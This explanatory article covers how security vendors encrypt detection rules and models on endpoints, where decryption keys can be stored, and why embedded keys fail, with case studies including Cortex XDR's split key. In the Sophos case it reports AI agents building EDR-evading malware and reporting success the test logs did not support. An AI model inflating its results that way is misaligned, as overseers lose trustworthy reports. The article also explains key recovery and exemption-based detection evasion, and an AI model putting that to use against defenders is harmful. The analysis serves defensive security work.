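# Protecting Shipped Detection Models and Rule Sets from Extraction: Encryption at Rest, Embedded Keys and Their Limits

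## What vendors ship to endpoints and what they try to hide

Endpoint security software runs on a laptop, phone or server (an endpoint), watches its files and programs, and decides which are malicious. Antivirus programs are the oldest kind. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products came later; besides blocking malware, they record what programs do and send the records to a central console, where analysts can search them. How well either kind works depends on what its vendor knows about malware. The vendor delivers that knowledge in updates containing signatures of known files, rules about suspicious behaviour, machine-learning models, thresholds, and lists of things to ignore. Together these make up the product's detection content.

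Much of this content has to sit on the customer's machine, so the customer and anyone else who obtains the product can inspect it. Vendors therefore often encrypt the content on disk, and some also obscure the code that uses it. How well this protects the content depends on what it is, who wants it and why, and where the vendor keeps the key, since the product must be able to decrypt whatever it uses.

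### Why detection happens on the endpoint

Vendors ship detection models and rules to endpoints mainly because detection has to be fast. When a user opens a program, the product must reach a verdict before the program does any damage, and an ordinary machine starts programs and opens files all day. Sending each one to a remote service and waiting for the answer would slow the machine noticeably. A laptop may also have no connection, or an intruder may cut it. Many customers will not let the contents of their documents leave their premises, and remote scanning adds bandwidth and server costs.

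*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 peer-reviewed works, gives much the same reasons for running machine-learning models of any sort on the device: privacy, latency and bandwidth. It also lists drawbacks: the device's memory, processor and battery limit how complex a model can be, and maintenance takes more work. Developers usually train the model elsewhere, often on a large server, and compress it before shipping.

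*The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026), an article for the security firm TrustedSec, describes the typical security product as a mix of pattern rules, behavioural logic, lists of trusted items, quick preliminary filters, lookups to the vendor's cloud service, and local classifiers. Vendors can keep the cloud part out of customers' hands, but a product that makes decisions on the machine needs some of its decision logic on or near that machine.

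### The kinds of detection content

Vendors use different names and file formats, but the following pieces recur. The last column gives the reason some are more sensitive than others.

| Kind | What it holds | What someone reading it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A fingerprint of one known malicious file, or a byte sequence typical of it | Which samples the vendor already knows |
| Pattern rule | A condition over several strings or structural traits, often in the widely used YARA style | Which traits of a malware family the vendor's analysts rely on |
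| Behavioural rule | A series of actions by a running program that together count as suspicious | Which techniques the product watches for, and at what point it reacts |
| Exemption | A condition under which a rule does not fire | Where the product stays silent |
| Feature extractor | Code that turns a file or event into numbers | Which properties the model can take into account, and which it ignores |
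| Detection model | Learned parameters, such as weights or decision trees | How much each property counts |
| Threshold | The score above which the product raises an alarm | How much suspicion the product tolerates |

Exemptions are probably the most sensitive item in the table. A rule that catches a technique used by intruders will often catch the same technique in a backup program or an administrator's script, so the vendor or the customer adds a condition to suppress the false alarm. Each exemption marks activity that the product could detect but is set to ignore. Customers' own settings belong in this category too. Elze notes that the policy that selects the engines, thresholds and excluded locations is often readable on the endpoint, even when the vendor protects its rules.

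The feature extractor gets less attention than the model but matters about as much, because someone who steals the model needs the extractor to know what the model's inputs mean. The extractor is ordinary program code, so encrypting only the model file leaves the extractor unprotected.

### A detector small enough to check by hand

A toy detector makes these distinctions concrete. Suppose a vendor measures two features of every file, *a* and *b*; *a* might express how much of the file looks scrambled, and *b* how unusual its origin is. The model first computes

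log-odds = 2*a* + *b* − 3

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the file is malicious, so zero means even odds. The logistic function turns them into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The product raises an alarm when *p* exceeds 0.5.

A file with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 has log-odds of 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 and a probability of about 0.88, so the product raises an alarm. A file with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 has log-odds of 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 and a probability of about 0.27, so it passes. Since *p* exceeds 0.5 exactly when the log-odds exceed zero, the verdict depends only on which side of the line 2*a* + *b* = 3 a file falls on.

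The vendor of this detector has only the weights 2 and 1, the constant −3, the threshold 0.5, and the definitions of *a* and *b* to hide. If the vendor doubles both weights and the constant, the log-odds become 4*a* + 2*b* − 6. The line and every verdict stay the same, but the probabilities for the two files move to about 0.98 and 0.12. Someone who only wants to predict alarms can therefore use a model whose weights and constant all differ from the vendor's. Recovering the vendor's actual parameters takes more than alarms, but a few well-chosen queries are enough for someone with access to the scores.

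With one added exemption, files from a certain business partner never cause an alarm. The first file still scores 0.88, but it now passes if it comes from that partner. The exemption can't be inferred from the weights, and someone could test ordinary files for a long time without finding it.

### Who the attacker is and what the attacker wants

The main attacker to consider here runs a copy of the product, whether paid for, on trial or stolen, on a machine they control. They can read the disk, install other software, disconnect the network, and restore the machine to an earlier state after each experiment. Honest customers with administrator rights, independent researchers and rival vendors have the same technical access. An intruder on someone else's computer starts at a disadvantage, often with few rights and with the product already monitoring the machine, which is one reason to study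 a private copy first.

Four aims are worth keeping apart, because hiding the content affects them very differently.

Criminals commonly aim for evasion, which means changing malicious material until the detector no longer flags it. They can do this without the detector's exact content by testing a file, seeing the alarm, changing the file and testing again, and there has been a market for such testing. In May 2025, an international police operation seized AVCheck, a large service that criminals used to check whether various antivirus tools would detect their malware (CyberScoop, 2025). INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, cites the Dutch police's description of it as one of the most widely used services of its type in the world. Its customers paid to learn whether a product would raise an alarm,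 without seeing the rules behind it. Reading the rules would still help them, because it would reduce the number of trials and reveal exemptions that trials would probably miss.

Some attackers want to copy the vendor's intellectual property. A competitor who only wants a working detector may be satisfied with a substitute that gives the same answers, as the doubled toy model does, but one who wants the analysts' handwritten rules and the reasoning in them needs the text. Research on protecting on-device models has concentrated on preventing copying. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that intellectual property was the subject of about a quarter of the attack papers in their review and half of the defence papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, in which somebody alters an input so that the model misjudges it, but none of the defence papers did. The review covers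 on-device models of every kind, so the proportions may not carry over to security products. Buyers still have reason to be cautious, because a method designed to stop copying may do nothing to stop evasion.

The content can also reveal valuable information about other things, and to get it the attacker needs the content itself or something very close to it. Exemptions reveal such information, as does the difference between two successive updates, which shows what the vendor has just corrected. The most serious case is a rule that describes a software flaw with no patch yet.

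Detection filters can reveal vulnerabilities that have not been patched, a problem that TippingPoint, then part of the network company 3Com, faced in 2007. Its intrusion prevention system was a network appliance rather than endpoint software, but customers likewise had physical possession of it. The company's Zero Day Initiative bought undisclosed vulnerabilities from researchers. As Help Net Security's *3Com’s Zero Day Initiative Alleviates First Threat Discovered Through Program* explained, the researcher kept the flaw confidential until the affected vendor issued a patch, while TippingPoint's customers received a protective filter. At the Black Hat conference, Maynor and Graham (2007) of Errata Security pointed out that the patch often came long after the filter, which gave anyone who could read the filter time to exploit the flaw. They had decrypted the filters with a key included in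 the update. Dark Reading's *Black Hat*, previewing their talk, reported Graham's claim that at least two hacking groups had already written attacks from one TippingPoint filter, and that Errata had done the same with signatures from Cisco, Juniper Networks and McAfee.

According to iTnews' *Black hat IPS reverse engineering poses 'serious threat'*, 3Com stopped including these filters in regular updates on 22 May 2007 and afterwards supplied them only on request, to verified parties who had signed a strict nondisclosure agreement. It also strengthened storage and delivery, while maintaining that early protection was worth the risk and that any product with such filters could be reverse engineered in the same way. The claim about the two groups rests on Graham's word. He later qualified his wider point on the company's blog, Errata Security (2012), conceding that reversing the signatures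 was a little harder than one might think and that they held less detail about vulnerabilities than a malicious hacker might hope for. The episode shows that a detection rule can disclose details of the vulnerability it covers. How much it discloses depends on the rule, and one precise enough to avoid false alarms will tend to disclose a lot.

The last aim is tampering, which means altering the content, changing the settings or stopping the product. This usually doesn't require reading the content, because an intruder can switch off a rule without knowing what it contains. Stolen access to the management console, which lets an administrator disable protections remotely, is more useful for this than any decrypted file.

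### Hiding content and protecting it from change

Product literature often blurs the distinction between confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read the content, and integrity, which means that nobody can tamper with it unnoticed. Encryption mainly provides confidentiality, while the standard tool for integrity is a digital signature (unrelated to malware signatures).

To sign an update, the vendor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole file, and processes it with a private key that never leaves the vendor. The product carries the matching public key, checks the file against it, and refuses to load anything that fails. The public key can verify signatures but cannot make them, so it does not need to be secret. This is a major practical advantage over encryption, which needs a decryption key that is usable on the customer's machine.

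In the toy detector, an intruder might change the constant from −3 to −30. The first file would then have log-odds of −25, and practically nothing would trigger an alarm. A signature check detects this change, but the intruder can still read the values 2, 1 and −3 in the signed file because signing doesn't encrypt it.

Encryption does not substitute for signing. If the product uses a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts, anyone who recovers the key can encrypt altered rules just as the vendor would. A product that relies on encryption for both secrecy and authenticity then loses both. Signing alone is not enough either, because a correctly signed file may be old, so the product must also check that an update is newer than what it already has. That check runs on the endpoint, where someone with full control of the machine can try to remove it. Removing it matters far more on a victim's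 machine than on the attacker's own test machine, where it weakens only the attacker's protection. Vendors therefore add tamper protection, which guards the product's files and processes even against local administrators.

A vendor can therefore largely secure integrity on the machines of customers who want it, but confidentiality has to hold even on machines whose owners may be doing everything they can to break it.

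### How attackers come by a copy

Criminals can get these products despite vendors' efforts to stop them. Lawfare observed in May 2025 that criminals cannot easily buy enterprise security products for this sort of testing, but have found a way around the obstacle. *Top Tier Target*, by the vendor SentinelOne, gives the fullest account. Forums and messaging channels trade access to consoles and installers, some of it for a limited period. Criminals take customers' logins from the logs of password-stealing malware, and some groups have offered employees upwards of $20,000 for inside help. Others sell time on private test systems, which let a buyer try malware against several products without obtaining any of them. The ransomware group Nitrogen poses as a real company, using lookalike domains and email addresses, and buys genuine licences from small resellers who check little. Leaked material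 from another group, Black Basta, showed its operators testing against SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before launching attacks.

SentinelOne has a commercial interest in the subject, but other companies have described individual cases firsthand. In November 2024 Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported on an extortion attempt against a client. Its investigators found two machines from outside the client's environment running older versions of the company's own endpoint agent, Cortex XDR. The attacker had installed the agent on these virtual machines to test a tool for bypassing such products. Because the machines were connected to the client's network, the investigators could see the attacker's files, including an installer for another EDR product and video recordings of the tool being used against several vendors' agents. The attempt to bypass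 Cortex in this intrusion failed.

Huntress, another vendor, reported a simpler case in September 2025. Someone researching a rival product clicked on a Huntress advertisement, started an ordinary trial and installed the agent. Analysts recognised the machine's name from earlier incidents and removed the agent 84 minutes after installation. Huntress says attackers often download security products to evaluate them, but this person's purpose is less clear because they had also bought a Malwarebytes subscription, apparently for protection.

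The most elaborate example became public around the beginning of June 2026. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a test laboratory discovered when an unfamiliar machine, registered under a customer's account, set off alerts. The attacker had built separate virtual machines for the Sophos and CrowdStrike agents, and a third with no EDR product as a control. AI agents working through Cursor, a commercial programming tool, wrote and tested malware, while a person reviewed the results. The laboratory produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. The AI agents reported that early versions mostly failed and later ones got past the products almost every time. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support these reports and could not explain the discrepancy, so the success rate is best treated as unknown. There is better support for the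 gain in speed. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that weeks of manual work were reduced to days, and that the same operator later deployed ransomware and stole data.

Each of these cases came to light because the copy stayed connected and reported to its vendor, as EDR agents normally do. A copy that somebody runs offline, or unpacks and reads, sends no report. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often this happens, and they lean towards careless attackers. Vendors can cut off a leaked installation, as SentinelOne says it does, which makes the agent much less useful for testing but leaves the files on the attacker's disk.

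None of the three investigations found anyone decrypting detection content. As far as anyone could tell, the attackers ran the products and watched for alarms, which encrypting the rules would not have prevented. Elze offers evidence that outsiders also read the content. He reports that his firm examined five commercial endpoint products and that language models cut the work of understanding them from weeks to days, with a human still checking the results. He does not name the products or publish measurements, and his firm has a professional interest in how such products fail. But his explanation of why the products are hard to keep from outsiders matches the other accounts. He says copies turn up on university download sites, in trials, in public code repositories and in badly configured cloud storage, and that vendors' sales restrictions mostly slow down independent researchers who would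 have reported what they found.

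## Encryption at rest and where the key can be kept

When a vendor encrypts its detection content, the protection depends mostly on where the product gets the key, which it has to obtain without the user's help. The choice of cipher matters little, because strong ciphers are free and well tested.

### How symmetric encryption works

Symmetric encryption uses one secret value, the key, both to scramble data and to restore it. The usual choice is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed and the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2001. AES works on 16-byte blocks. If the key is 128 bits (16 bytes) long, each block goes through ten rounds of mixing; 192-bit keys use twelve rounds and 256-bit keys use fourteen. In a typical round, the cipher replaces every byte with another from a fixed table, shifts bytes to new positions,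 blends them with their neighbours, and combines the result with material computed from the key. The procedure is public and every step has an inverse, so anyone with the key can run the rounds backwards.

The toy detector from the previous section fits in one 16-byte block, because its weights, constant and threshold (2, 1, −3 and 0.5) take four bytes each in a common number format. After encryption they look random. If the vendor changes the constant from −3 to −4 and encrypts the block again with the same key, about half of the 128 bits flip. Someone comparing the two versions can tell that the block changed, but not how.

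Files are usually longer than one block, and a "mode of operation" sets how the cipher handles successive blocks so that identical passages do not produce identical output. Some modes also attach a tag that lets anyone with the key detect any change.

No known attack on full AES-128 does much better than trying keys one after another. There are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tests ten million keys a second would need roughly 10^24 years to try them all.

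### What an encrypted file is safe from

The most familiar form of encryption at rest is laptop disk encryption. The key depends on a password, a security chip, or both, so a thief who has only the disk can't read it. The laptop's owner benefits from the encryption and so wants to protect the key. When a product ships with encrypted detection content, the machine's owner may be the attacker, and the product must still decrypt its rules whenever the machine starts.

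Encryption does protect against several ordinary leaks. An administrator who opens a rule file out of curiosity sees nothing useful. Someone who finds an update in a backup or badly configured cloud storage, but doesn't have the program that reads it, has no key unless the vendor put the key in the update, as TippingPoint did. Encryption also helps avoid false alarms, because signature files can contain fragments of malware that another company's scanner may flag if the files are stored unencrypted.

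There is better evidence on automated scans, which download thousands of programs and search them for models. Most of it concerns phone apps. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of model extraction from devices, describes a 2019 tool that scanned 16,500 Google Play apps and extracted 211 deep-learning models, of which only 19.2% were encrypted. A later study of three app stores found that between 34% and 76% of the models had no protection, depending on the store. Such scans unpack an app and look for files in recognisable model formats. Encryption hides the format, so each app has to be examined individually. Nayan and colleagues conclude that even traditional encryption is highly effective against extraction on this scale.

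That conclusion is about copying files. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that automated reuse of models is harder to stop, based on work on DeMistify, a tool that finds the model in an app, identifies the code needed to run it and generates scripts that make the app run the model on demand. It succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. That figure does not separate out the apps that encrypted their models, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues take it as evidence that encryption and code obfuscation are insufficient against this kind of reuse. Nayan and colleagues were more doubtful that attacks on running apps could work in bulk, partly because some apps require registration before they use their model.

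Protection from mass scanning matters less to a security vendor than to the maker of a phone app, because there are only a few dozen widely used endpoint products and an attacker who cares about one will analyze it individually.

### Six places for a key

A product that runs unattended can get its key in a limited number of ways. Most real designs combine some of those below. "Offline" in the last column means the product can decrypt its content without a network connection.

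| Where the key is | Who can still obtain it | Does one recovered key open every installation? | Offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant in the program | Anyone with a copy of the program | Yes | Yes |
| Parts in several files on the same disk | Anyone with a copy of those files | Yes | Yes |
| A value computed from machine identifiers | Anyone who knows the method and can read or guess the identifiers | No, but the method works everywhere | Yes |
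| A server, with a copy cached on the machine | Whoever controls a machine that the server accepts | Yes, if the server gives every machine the same key | Only after the first fetch |
| The operating system's key store | Programs running under the right account, and often any administrator | Yes, if the vendor stores the same key everywhere | Yes, once the key is there |
| A chip that will not export it | Nobody, short of an attack on the chip, though whoever controls the machine can often make the chip use it | No | Yes, after enrolment |

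The third column concerns keys. Giving each installation its own key often does little to protect detection content, because the vendor sends more or less the same rules to every customer. An attacker who decrypts one copy has in effect read the other customers' rules too. Separate keys do help protect content that differs between customers, such as exemptions a company has written for itself. They also stop an attacker from using a key taken from one machine to prepare altered files for another.

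### Keys on the same disk as the data

The simplest design writes the key into the program as a constant. Nayan and colleagues cite earlier work that found keys inside the same app packages as the encrypted models. A slightly more careful design assembles the key from pieces kept in several files, or computes it from a constant. The key is embedded in both designs, because the product contains everything needed to produce it.

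Let D stand for everything on the disk, including the program, and K for the key. If the product computes the key from the disk's contents by a fixed procedure f, then

K = f(D)

The conditional entropy H(K | D) measures the uncertainty about K that remains once somebody knows D. Here it is zero whatever the cipher, because D leaves only one possible value for K. Having the whole disk therefore removes all uncertainty about the key, which may be 128 bits for someone who has only the encrypted file.

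Encryption can remain secure even when an attacker has enough information to identify the key uniquely. A few encrypted blocks and their original contents are enough to single out one AES key, for all practical purposes, but nobody can find it because the only known method is to try keys. An embedded key takes far less work to recover. The product computes it every time it starts, usually in a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware, and the instructions for doing so are in the program. Anyone who has the disk can repeat the computation or run the program to do it.

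An attacker can find a key stored as a plain constant without understanding the program. A 16-byte key can start at about 5 × 10^7 positions in a 50 MB program, which gives about 2^25.6 candidates, so the encryption provides less than 26 bits of security instead of the 128 bits AES-128 offers. Decrypting the file with a wrong candidate produces noise, while the right one produces recognisable rules or a model. A computer that would take 10^24 years to try all AES-128 keys can try these candidates in five seconds.

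A longer embedded key does not make extraction harder. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, so an attacker searching the program for it has 16 fewer starting positions to try than for a 16-byte key. A better mode of operation doesn't help either. If the mode attaches an authentication tag, anyone who has the key can compute a valid tag for altered rules, and the tag makes it easier to confirm a guessed key because it matches only when the key is right. Encrypting twice with two embedded keys leaves both keys in the same program for the attacker to find.

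Splitting the key defeats the blind search. Take a four-bit key, 1011. The vendor picks a random part, 0110, and computes a second part, 1101, so that combining the two bit by bit (1 where they differ, 0 where they agree) gives 1011 again. Either part alone reveals nothing about the key. If two people each keep one part, this is a sound way to share a secret. When both parts are full 16-byte values hidden somewhere in the same 50 MB, there are about 2.5 × 10^15 pairs of positions to try, which would take the computer in the example eight years.

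An analyst doesn't have to search blindly, though, because the program reads both parts and combines them. Following the program shows the analyst where the parts are and what happens to them. Splitting the key into more pieces, or putting a chain of calculations between them, slows this work down, but H(K | D) stays at zero and the analyst has to do the work only once. If it takes 80 hours and the vendor then sends daily updates for a year under the same scheme, the work comes to about 13 minutes per update. If the analyst publishes the method, the next person has almost no work to do. Elze's observation that language models have cut the study of a product from weeks to days applies to this one-time work.

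White-box cryptography is meant to make that one-time work much larger by hiding the key from someone who can read and run the program.

### Keys computed from the machine

Some programs compute the key from properties of the computer, such as a serial number, the machine's name or an identifier that the operating system created at installation. The encrypted files then don't open on another computer. This helps against an intruder who steals files from a customer's machine to study them elsewhere, unless the intruder also copies the identifiers.

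The protection is weak because identifiers were never meant to be secret. Any program on the machine can read many of them, and an attacker running their own copy of the product can read them all. Some are also stored on the disk, so a disk image includes them. If the identifier is only in the hardware, the disk no longer determines the key and H(K | D) is above zero, but it cannot exceed the uncertainty about the identifier. A 32-bit serial number has about 4.3 × 10^9 possible values, which the same computer would try in about seven minutes.

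Updates complicate the use of per-machine keys, because a vendor normally distributes one update file to all customers. Either the vendor's servers must encrypt every update separately for each machine, or the product must decrypt the shared file with a shared key and re-encrypt the contents with the machine's own key. In the second design, the shared key is also embedded in the product, so an attacker can extract it and ignore the machine's key.

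### Keys from a server: Apple's Core ML

A vendor can keep the key out of the shipped package by delivering it from a server. Apple offers this for Core ML, its framework for running machine-learning models inside apps. Core ML is meant for apps in general, not specifically for security products, but Apple's documentation is detailed enough to show how server delivery works and what its drawbacks are.

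Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), a talk for developers, explains how to encrypt a Core ML model. The developer requests a key in Xcode, Apple's programming environment, and specifies their team. Apple's servers generate the key, store it and send a copy back to Xcode. Xcode then encrypts the model while it compiles the app, as Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* explains. Developers can also encrypt models that they distribute separately through Apple's cloud.

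On the user's device, the app loads the model with the same kind of call it would use for any other model. At the first load, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it. Core ML decrypts the model in memory, while the copy in the file system stays encrypted. Later loads use the stored key and need no network connection.

Somebody who downloads the app package and takes it apart therefore finds an encrypted model and no key, and K cannot be derived from the package's contents. This is an improvement over an embedded key and takes the developer little effort. But the server must give the key to every legitimate installation, and an attacker can have one. Since the developer encrypts a bundled model once, when building the app, the same key must open that model on every user's device. The developer also keeps a copy of the key, which Apple suggests sharing with colleagues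 through a secure repository, where its safety depends on the team's habits.

Pastuszak (2026), a consultant at the security firm Securing, describes trying to extract the key in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*. He found that Core ML uses AES-128 and that FairPlay, Apple's heavily obfuscated copy-protection system, both delivers the key and decrypts the model. He couldn't extract the key, so he couldn't decrypt the model file. However, he could control a running app, give the model inputs he chose and alter its predictions, which was enough to use somebody else's encrypted model. This is one consultant's attempt, and a more persistent one might get further. His result agrees with the DeMistify finding that a model can remain available to whoever controls the device even when the key is well hidden.

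Much of this resistance comes from Apple's control over the operating system. A security vendor whose product runs on Windows or Linux can copy the server part of the design, but it would have to store the cached key using what those systems provide, on a machine that a local administrator can inspect.

Server delivery also makes the product depend on the server. If the device has no connection at the first load, the model does not load, and the developer can only report an error. A reply in *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, suggests loading the model as soon as the user first opens the app, when a connection is more likely. In July 2025, developers on the same forum described a worse failure in *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, where encrypted models in released apps suddenly stopped loading because the key server returned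 no key. One developer noted that issuing a new key would not help existing users until they updated the app. Another team saw the same error for all its production users, but it was gone the next day. They suspected a temporary fault on Apple's side, though the thread does not establish the cause.

Losing access to the key server is an annoyance for users of a flower-recognition app, but a detector that cannot load its model leaves the machine less protected. An intruder could exploit this by blocking a newly installed machine's access to the server. The vendor can ship a simpler fallback model, but an attacker can also open any model that the detector can open without the server.

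Hardware support can also limit encryption. In *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips*, a developer reports that an encrypted model loaded on Macs with M2 and M4 chips but failed as unsupported on a 2019 Intel MacBook Air, which loaded the unencrypted version. Apple now directs developers of custom neural networks to a newer framework called Core AI, according to Gubarenko's notes from a question session with Apple engineers (*WWDC26*, 2026). Core ML remains available for more traditional models such as decision trees, which malware classifiers often use.

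Unlike the offline designs, a server lets the vendor withhold the key from expired trials and licences known to be stolen. This would not have stopped the Nitrogen group, which bought genuine licences, and it does not help once a machine has cached the key.

### Key stores and hardware-bound keys

Operating systems give programs a way to keep secrets, such as the Data Protection API on Windows and the keychain on Apple's systems. The system encrypts the secret with a key of its own, tied to a user account or the machine, and releases the secret to programs that run under the right account or have the right permission. This is a sensible way to protect a password from other users of the same computer or from someone who steals the disk.

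A security product usually starts before anyone logs in, so the key it keeps in the store cannot depend on a user's password. On an ordinary PC, the administrator can run other programs under the product's account, and the store cannot distinguish their requests from the product's own. Phone owners normally lack administrator rights, so an attacker has to break the phone's own protections first.

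The key also has to get into the store. If the installer takes it from the installation package, anyone with the package can take it too. Fetching the key from a server avoids this. The developer who opened the forum thread *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model* does so to prevent theft of a model on iOS and macOS. A server sends the encrypted model and the key, and the app keeps the key in the keychain. The developer also wanted the decrypted model never to touch the disk. Loading it from memory gave correct predictions, but every one was drastically slower than with the model that Core ML had compiled in the usual way. To get the faster predictions, the app had to write the decrypted files to a temporary folder and delete them afterwards, which briefly left the model readable on the disk.

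A hardware-bound key is a stronger version of the key store. PCs commonly have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a security chip or a protected function of the processor, and recent phones have comparable hardware. When the product is first installed, this hardware generates a key pair and releases only the public key, which the vendor's server uses to encrypt the symmetric key that opens the detection content. Only the same hardware can decrypt the symmetric key, and it will not export its private key. Someone who copies the entire disk to another machine can't open the content there, because decryption depends on a value that is not on the disk.

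Keeping the key in a chip gives less protection on the original machine, because the chip decrypts on request and an attacker with full control can make the request or wait until the product does. Such chips are also slow, so they normally decrypt only the short symmetric key and pass it to the product, which decrypts the large files itself. From then on, the symmetric key and the decrypted rules are in ordinary memory. A chip can be set to decrypt only if the machine started with approved software. This keeps out an attacker who has replaced the operating system, but not an administrator of an approved system.

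Hardware binding protects a customer's content if the disk is stolen and ties each installation to one machine, but it does little against an attacker who has bought both the machine and the licence.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and hard-coded keys

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. The best known, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it and knows everything about it except the key. This matters because an army has to distribute its equipment widely, and it can replace a key overnight but not a whole system.

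When the key is embedded, an opponent who captures the system also captures the key. The only remaining secret is the procedure that assembles the key, and Kerckhoffs advised against relying on that kind of secret. He also required that the correspondents be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they liked. An embedded key is written down and shipped with the data it protects. The vendor can change it, but the next update delivers the new key to the same recipients.

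The principle is that a design should stay safe even when its details are known. Hiding those details still slows an opponent down, which a vendor may have reason to want.

Modern guidance treats a hard-coded key as a software flaw. MITRE lists it as *CWE-321* in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. MITRE defines the weakness as the use of a hard-coded, unchangeable cryptographic key, classes it under hard-coded credentials, and links it to reliance on security through obscurity. It rates the likelihood of exploitation as high and warns that such a key makes it significantly more likely that someone will recover the encrypted data. MITRE also considers automated analysis highly effective at finding this flaw, including analysis of compiled programs without running them. A vendor can use such tools to check its product before release, and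 anyone who has the released program can use them too.

Most of the examples in the entry are more dangerous than a readable rule file. They include a WiFi router whose fixed key gave outsiders full control and a 2022 study of industrial control products from ten vendors, several of which used hard-coded keys for critical functions. Those keys protect customers' equipment, whereas a key that only decrypts detection content doesn't give anyone control of a machine. An assessor who finds such a key should therefore check what else it does. If the product also uses it to verify updates, the case is much closer to MITRE's examples.

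### Delay and legal protection

A vendor can accept all of this and still encrypt its rules, arguing that it never expected permanent secrecy and that encryption delays extraction and strengthens its legal position at very little cost.

How long encryption keeps rules secret depends on how often the vendor changes the scheme. Suppose an outsider needs ten days to work out how the product derives its key, and the vendor issues new rules every day. From the eleventh day on, the outsider can read each update within minutes of its release, so encryption protects the current rules for 10 days of the year, or less than 3% of the time. If the vendor changes the derivation every three months, and the outsider needs three days to catch up each time, the current rules are protected for 19 days, or about 5% of the year. These figures are invented, but in general, encrypting new rules causes no further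 delay once the outsider has worked out the scheme.

This is a problem for the content that most needs a delay. A filter for an unpatched flaw, like TippingPoint's, should stay secret until the patch is out, but somebody may have worked out the scheme months before the vendor ships the filter. Delay is a more reasonable aim when the rules lose their value within days, the vendor actually changes its scheme, and the product would still detect most attacks after its rules became public.

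Encrypting a model or rule set can also strengthen a vendor's legal position. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, subject to exceptions that include some security research. The measure need not be strong. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the scrambling on DVDs was too weak to count, although programmers had already broken it. Trade secret law in the United States and the European Union protects information only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and encryption is easy to cite as one of them. Trade secret law in both places generally does not treat taking apart a lawfully acquired product as improper in itself, so vendors also rely on licence terms that forbid it. How far courts enforce those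 terms varies between countries.

The law can restrain a competitor, which has assets to lose and may have to explain in court where its rules came from. For a vendor mainly worried about copying by rivals, an embedded key and a clear licence may be a proportionate measure. The law does much less to deter a ransomware group, and it can discourage honest researchers.

Neither argument applies to exemptions. An attacker who reads one can use it the same day, usually against every customer who has the same rule, and it keeps working until the vendor notices and narrows it.

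## Embedded keys in shipped security products

Outsiders have read detection content that Palo Alto Networks, Apple and Microsoft ship to customers' machines, though each company protects it differently. Palo Alto encrypted its behavioural rules with a strong cipher and shipped the key in two pieces. Apple lightly encodes the patterns in one of its malware removers, and the program decodes them when it starts. Microsoft compresses and signs Defender's signature files but uses no secret key to hide them.

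If an embedded key gives little secrecy against whoever controls the machine, the strength of the cipher should make little difference, while the decrypted contents should matter a great deal. The three cases fit this fairly well, although the products are very different.

### Cortex XDR: a strong cipher and a split key

Cortex XDR is the Palo Alto agent that an extortionist had installed on test machines in the 2024 case described earlier. Its updates contain dozens of packages, including pattern rules, behavioural rules, and local models for executables, scripts and office documents. During a red team exercise, Manuel Feifel, a researcher at the Swiss security company InfoGuard Labs, saw version 8.8 of the agent detect techniques in the team's software that had previously gone unnoticed. The console gave few details of what had triggered the alarms, so he decided to read the behavioural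 rules.

Palo Alto writes the rules in CLIPS, a language NASA developed in the 1980s for expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and if-then rules. The agent records facts as they occur, for example that process 41 has started or has read the memory of the Windows component that handles logins. When the engine finds all the facts a rule lists, it adds a new fact, such as an alarm. A rule can also require that a fact be absent, which is how the most important exemption worked.

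The rules came as encrypted files of about 1.3 MB, one for each supported version of the agent. The files were encrypted with AES-256, so attacking the cipher directly was impractical. Part of the key material came from a fixed string in the agent's program, and the rest came from an unencrypted configuration file on the same disk. Only a portion of the string went into the key, which InfoGuard Labs thought might be an attempt at obfuscation. The keys appeared to be the same for all customers and versions.

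Feifel got past this split key without searching the disk for its two pieces. He found the program's decryption routine, copied the decrypted rules out of memory, and worked out the key afterwards. Debugging messages that the developers had left in the program helped him find the routine, and language models helped him interpret the machine code. He describes identifying the algorithm and the key as relatively straightforward with that help.

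Palo Alto left a much larger file, about 15 MB, unencrypted next to the encrypted rules. It listed each rule's name, severity, covered technique and agent response. The security company SafeBreach had already shown that someone could use this file to avoid certain detections. SafeBreach's Shmuel Cohen presented his work on Cortex at Black Hat Asia in April 2024. Dark Reading's *Evil XDR* reports that he had reverse-engineered the product and turned it into a tool for attackers, and that Palo Alto had by then fixed all but one of the weaknesses. Palo Alto therefore had good reason to assume, more than a year before InfoGuard contacted it, that outsiders were studying these files.

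### What the rules gave away

Many of the decrypted rules had their own exemptions. To test how much these mattered, InfoGuard Labs used a well-known Microsoft administration tool to copy the memory of the login component, a common way to steal passwords that Cortex normally blocks. One Cortex rule recognised the tool by a short, fixed sequence of memory reads, but listed circumstances in which it would ignore them. The researchers met one of those circumstances and the rule did not trigger, but another of Cortex's several rules for this technique blocked the copy.

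The engine also recorded any program that started in a particular way as exempt, and about half of all the behavioural rules did not fire on exempt programs. Anyone able to start a program could meet this condition. The exemption allowed the memory copy to go through without an alarm.

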